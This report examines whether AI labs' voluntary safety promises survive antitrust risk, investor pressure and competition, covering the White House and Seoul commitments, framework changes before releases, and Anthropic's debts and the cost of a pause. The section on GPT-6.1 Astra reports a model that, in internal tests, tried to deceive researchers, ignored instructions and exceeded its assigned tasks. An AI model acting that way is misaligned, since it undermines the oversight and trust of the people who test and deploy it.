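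Features like firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating would make a joint pause believable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement. Matching promises may carry the same legal risk. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* notes that promises that depend on each other can amount to a single joint commitment. Anthropic can publish Appendix A on its own with little risk, but if its rivals published matching versions after discussing them together, a court might infer an agreement.

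Courts may not accept safety as an excuse for restricting competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards closely monitored pauses meant to prevent a catastrophe, but a lab would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

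On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in California, although the labs had signed no agreement to slow down. The subscribers allege that Amodei's essay and the replies to it formed such an agreement, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, the Associated Press reported. They don't object to a lab slowing down by itself or to labs asking the government for regulation.

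The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007) that competitors' similar conduct is not enough without facts suggesting they agreed on it, and Musk committed to very little by saying "Dario is right". The vagueness that made the September statements weak promises may therefore help the companies in court. If each company had named a speed limit and accepted the others' terms, both the slowdown and the lawsuit would have been stronger.

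In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the labs' wider request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in that year's defence bill.

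Antitrust specialists mostly oppose an exemption too. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), respondents' most common answer was that existing law was adequate but that guidance from the agencies would help. For instance, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter telling companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A letter would only partly reassure labs, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue. One respondent warned that industries had long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards.

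Agreeing to share safety information is also different from agreeing to stop. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and pooled resources, none of which has to limit what a lab sells. An earlier article in Lawfare suggested modelling a safe harbour for such work on the existing exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Such a safe harbour would help labs verify each other's conduct, but they would still need separate legal protection to agree on a pause.

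Congress could remove most of the difficulty by requiring every frontier lab to stop at the same threshold. Each lab would then no longer have to guess whether its US rivals would stop too. US courts generally protect companies that lobby together for such a law.

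## Do the promises survive pressure from investors and competitors?

No law yet makes every US lab stop at the same threshold, so a lab that keeps a promise that hurts its business has to do so while its rivals continue and its investors expect it to grow. No frontier lab appears to have announced that its own policy required a pause. The evidence on how labs behave under this pressure therefore comes from promises that were easier to keep, and from a few cases where a lab stood to lose something valuable.

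### What 16 companies promised the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. Nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked how well all 16 had kept the promises. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

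The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which joined a year after the original signatories, scored 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight companies that signed in September 2023.

Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because they give Palantir zero in their text and full marks in a table. Companies also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws (34%). Their best result, 92% for marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies had no models that generate either and got the credit anyway. The other eight averaged 84%.

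A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. A company might guard its weights well and say little about it, since the details could help a thief. A positive score can also overstate what a company did, because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores don't measure whether a company did anything it would not have done without the promise. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but such reports also advertise the models.

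None of the 30 indicators required a company to hold back a product it wanted to sell. The closest one was whether the company gave its trust and safety team adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met that indicator, and the two highest scorers overall, OpenAI and Anthropic, failed it. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a company would pause.

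### The Seoul promises

The 16 original Seoul signatories promised to hold back models that exceeded their own risk thresholds. Nobody can yet judge whether they have kept that promise, because none appears to have announced that it had such a model. Their promise to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 is easier to check. METR's 2025 list of published frameworks covers 12 companies, including ten of the original signatories, so by that count about three-fifths kept the simplest part of the promise.

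Some of the ten did so only loosely. Elon Musk's company xAI met the deadline with a draft. It said it would finish the framework within three months but took six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety documentation, which it began publishing about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

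A published framework is also not necessarily a good one. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8% and 35%. It found that companies generally did not specify which model capabilities would make them pause development, so most of those that kept their promise to publish had no written condition for stopping that anyone could hold them to.

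### Google and DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in 2014. DeepMind's founders did not want a single company to control very powerful AI, and they spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would limit Google's say over their work. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind was in a weak bargaining position because it relied on Google's money. In 2019, it lost £477 million, and Google's parent company forgave £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt.

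Google doesn't seem to have broken a binding promise, since it and DeepMind never completed an agreement. But DeepMind's founders asked for independence after selling the company, when only Google, as the owner, could grant it. In 2023, as competition from OpenAI grew, Google merged DeepMind with its own AI research group.

Google's written promises lasted longer, from 2018 until February 2025. After employees protested against a military contract, the company promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. When it dropped both promises, it cited global competition for leadership in AI in an announcement co-written by Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders. Anthropic gave a similar reason a year later when it rewrote the RSP.

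### Rules that changed just before a release

OpenAI published a looser version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and released its o3 and o4-mini models the next day. Under the new version, OpenAI no longer tracked a model's ability to persuade people as a catastrophic risk. The new version also added the exception for rivals' dangerous models. OpenAI rated both o3 and o4-mini below its high-risk threshold in the areas it still tracked, and there is no evidence that the old rules would have blocked them. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI changed the rules to release the models, although it looks bad.

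On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Opus 4 was the first model it placed under ASL-3. Without the change, Anthropic would have had to show that its security could also stop sophisticated insiders, delay the release, or find an adequate interim measure. It replaced its earlier promise with its current judgement that such thefts were not the main danger. That judgement may have been sincere, but a company with a launch date has a strong incentive to reach it.

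OpenAI also promised in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI systems smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down requests for computing power from the team responsible and never came close to giving it that much. OpenAI broke up the team the same month. It had never said how it would measure the 20% or when the team would receive it, so the team had little basis for claiming its share when other projects needed the same chips.

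### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. It had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). In internal tests, however, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

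OpenAI's decision to cancel the release is good evidence that a lab under heavy competition can hold back a finished product. It is weaker evidence that promises work, because OpenAI applied its own internal standard and did not point to a published rule that required it to cancel. The decision seems to have depended mostly on the company's judgement at the time. Concern for its reputation probably contributed, since California was investigating OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and Altman had publicly backed a slowdown two weeks earlier. A model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions may also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had some commercial reasons to cancel.

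The sacrifice was also limited. OpenAI lost weeks of sales of a better model, but it did not have to stop building the next one. It had launched GPT-6 Astra that same month, so customers already had a new model, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic risked more when it refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026. It had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI to the US military, under usage rules that barred mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses lawful tools. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and Amodei publicly refused the day before.

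President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let a foreign adversary sabotage military systems. The label threatened Anthropic's sales to every business with military contracts. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public statements. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different law. The dispute was still unresolved in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. In October, Anthropic also listed the Pentagon among the risks it described to investors, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk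 factors include human extinction*.

A prior promise mattered more here than in the Astra case. Anthropic already had written limits, so the Pentagon had to ask for a change and Anthropic only had to refuse. Amodei's judgement at the time also supported refusing, because he argued that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The refusal also won the company admirers, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store that weekend.

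Two days before the refusal, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. The restrictions on military use were narrow, and Anthropic could keep them while developing its models as fast as before. The contract's full value was about 4% of Anthropic's first-quarter revenue, though the supply-chain label could have cost it far more. Revenue instead grew from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic showed some courage in risking the government's anger, but it hasn't shown that it would give up growth.

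### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic's stock market filings show how much it depends on that growth. Reports of its commitments to pay for computing vary widely. When the company filed its prospectus in October 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion, covering only leases of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud computing purchases, and put the total including leased chips at up to $750 billion. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion.

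The most complete figure is the total of about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases that Anthropic disclosed in its amended filing of 2 November, which includes contracts it signed after September. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the payments stretch over about two decades. The $417 billion in leases and $475 billion in purchases add up to $892 billion, so the smaller figure appears to be part of the larger one. The October totals in between probably reflect different choices of which contracts to count.

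Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their computers (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Across all its contracts, $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Most of Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn notes that many can use less or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic therefore told investors that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its obligations.

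Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Mowshowitz thinks one reason for the slowdown was that users disliked several of Anthropic's recent models while OpenAI had released an impressive one. If he is right, customers respond within months when a lab's models compare badly with its rivals', and they would respond the same way to a pause.

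### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz nevertheless concluded from the October filing that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took the filing to mean that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

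Anthropic's conduct since then partly contradicts that reading, because its 14-day wait after training a frontier model does not depend on what rivals do. But the wait is a small burden for a company with obligations on this scale.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to speed up its own research, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. This is worrying for anyone relying on the company's promises, because automated AI research, which it says it needs to compete, could also require it to delay under Appendix A.

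Axios suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because it is a public benefit corporation. Yet the price rose 17% above the offer price on the first day of trading. Perhaps investors didn't mind the company's freedom to put safety first, or didn't expect it to use that freedom in an expensive way.

### Staff wealth and OpenAI's delayed listing

Anthropic's employees, like its investors, would lose money if the company stopped. Their shares and options were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price, according to Cameron (2026) in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. With about 5,300 employees, that is an average of more than $40 million each, a figure Fore (2026) also gives in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The wealth is unevenly spread, but Cameron cites one estimate that up to 2,800 employees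 hold more than $10 million each.

If a pause halved the share price, the average employee would lose over $20 million on paper. Some would accept that, especially those who joined because they worried about AI, and people who are already rich may feel freer to act on principle. But Anthropic relies on its employees to report breaches and object to misleading Risk Reports, and they now have a lot to lose by doing so. Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Amodei has worried that AI workers put money before mission, and that the company asks job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero.

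ABC News reported that OpenAI is holding off on a listing in 2026 while it continues its safety work. The delay spares its managers from quarterly results and a daily share price at a time when they may need to cancel more models. OpenAI still faces pressure from its private investors and from staff who own shares. It also did not promise to stay private until it had met some safety condition, so it can list whenever it judges the time is right. Because it is private, OpenAI publishes less about its finances, and outsiders can't estimate what a pause would cost it as easily as they can for Anthropic.

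### What a three-month pause would cost

Suppose Anthropic trained and released no new models for three months but kept selling its existing ones, as it promised in 2023. A rough estimate of the cost needs four assumptions:

- Without a pause, revenue would grow by another 47%, from $17.0 billion in the third quarter to $24.9 billion.
- During a pause, revenue would stay at $17.0 billion.
- A quarter of the $69.8 billion due within the year, or about $17.5 billion, would fall due in those three months.
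- Other spending would stay at its third-quarter level. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion, of which $9.9 billion went on computing and $2.0 billion was a charge that involved no cash, leaving about $5.7 billion.

| Billions of dollars over three months | No pause | No new models | No new models and no sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 24.9 | 17.0 | 0 |
| Payments | 23.1 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Net cash | +1.8 | −6.1 | −23.1 |

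A pause on new models would therefore leave Anthropic about $8 billion worse off by the end of the quarter. Withdrawing its existing models as well would cost about $25 billion.

The estimate of payments is probably a little high, because it includes some pay in shares. Anthropic could also save money by serving customers with the chips it was no longer using for training. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term computing, some of which it could stop renewing. But revenue might fall instead of staying level. If Anthropic lost a quarter of existing sales, revenue would be $12.7 billion and the cost would rise to about $12 billion.

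The later effects could be larger. If the pause delayed Anthropic's revenue growth by one quarter, the company would lose money over the year that begins with the pause. The loss would equal the revenue it would otherwise have earned in the fourth quarter of that year, minus what it earned in the quarter before the pause. That is about $18 billion if revenue would otherwise have grown by 20% a quarter, and about $62 billion if it would have grown by 47%. The $40 billion that stopping cost the invented lab in the earlier example is between these two estimates.

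A pause might cost shareholders far more than it costs the company. Anthropic was worth $1.27 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost shareholders $127 billion. The company would have just as much cash, but the founders and employees who decide whether to pause would be less wealthy.

### Are the founders free to stop?

Anthropic's defenders could reply that it is much freer to stop than these figures suggest. Outside investors can't vote out its founders for ordering a pause, and the company has plenty of money. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and its offering then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Not all of that went to the company, because Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration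 Statement* (2026) also provided for existing stockholders to sell shares in the offering.

This reply is right for a short pause. Three months without new models would use up about 4% of the money Anthropic had in September, and three months without any sales would use up about 16%. Anthropic could afford either, so if it refuses to pause for that long, it will be because its leaders don't want to.

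A pause of several years would be harder to fund. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic would earn about $68 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion it owes for computing in the current year. It would also have to pay its staff. On the assumptions above, its September reserves would cover the gap for about six years, but only if sales held up and its payments did not rise as new data centres opened. Customers would probably pay less as its models fell years behind.

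Anthropic could have reduced this problem by negotiating contracts that let it suspend payments during a safety pause. According to the terms Sean reports, its contracts with Amazon and Microsoft don't include that right. Anthropic can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it, and the Microsoft contract only for a breach or for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. The minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, but the contracts it has signed since then make a long pause harder to afford.

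Even with control of Anthropic, its founders have their own reasons not to pause. They believe the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier, they own billions of dollars of its shares, and they would have to persuade staff not to leave for a rival that was still training models. Their control also means that if a serious accident convinced most outside shareholders that Anthropic should stop, those shareholders could not outvote founders who wanted to continue.
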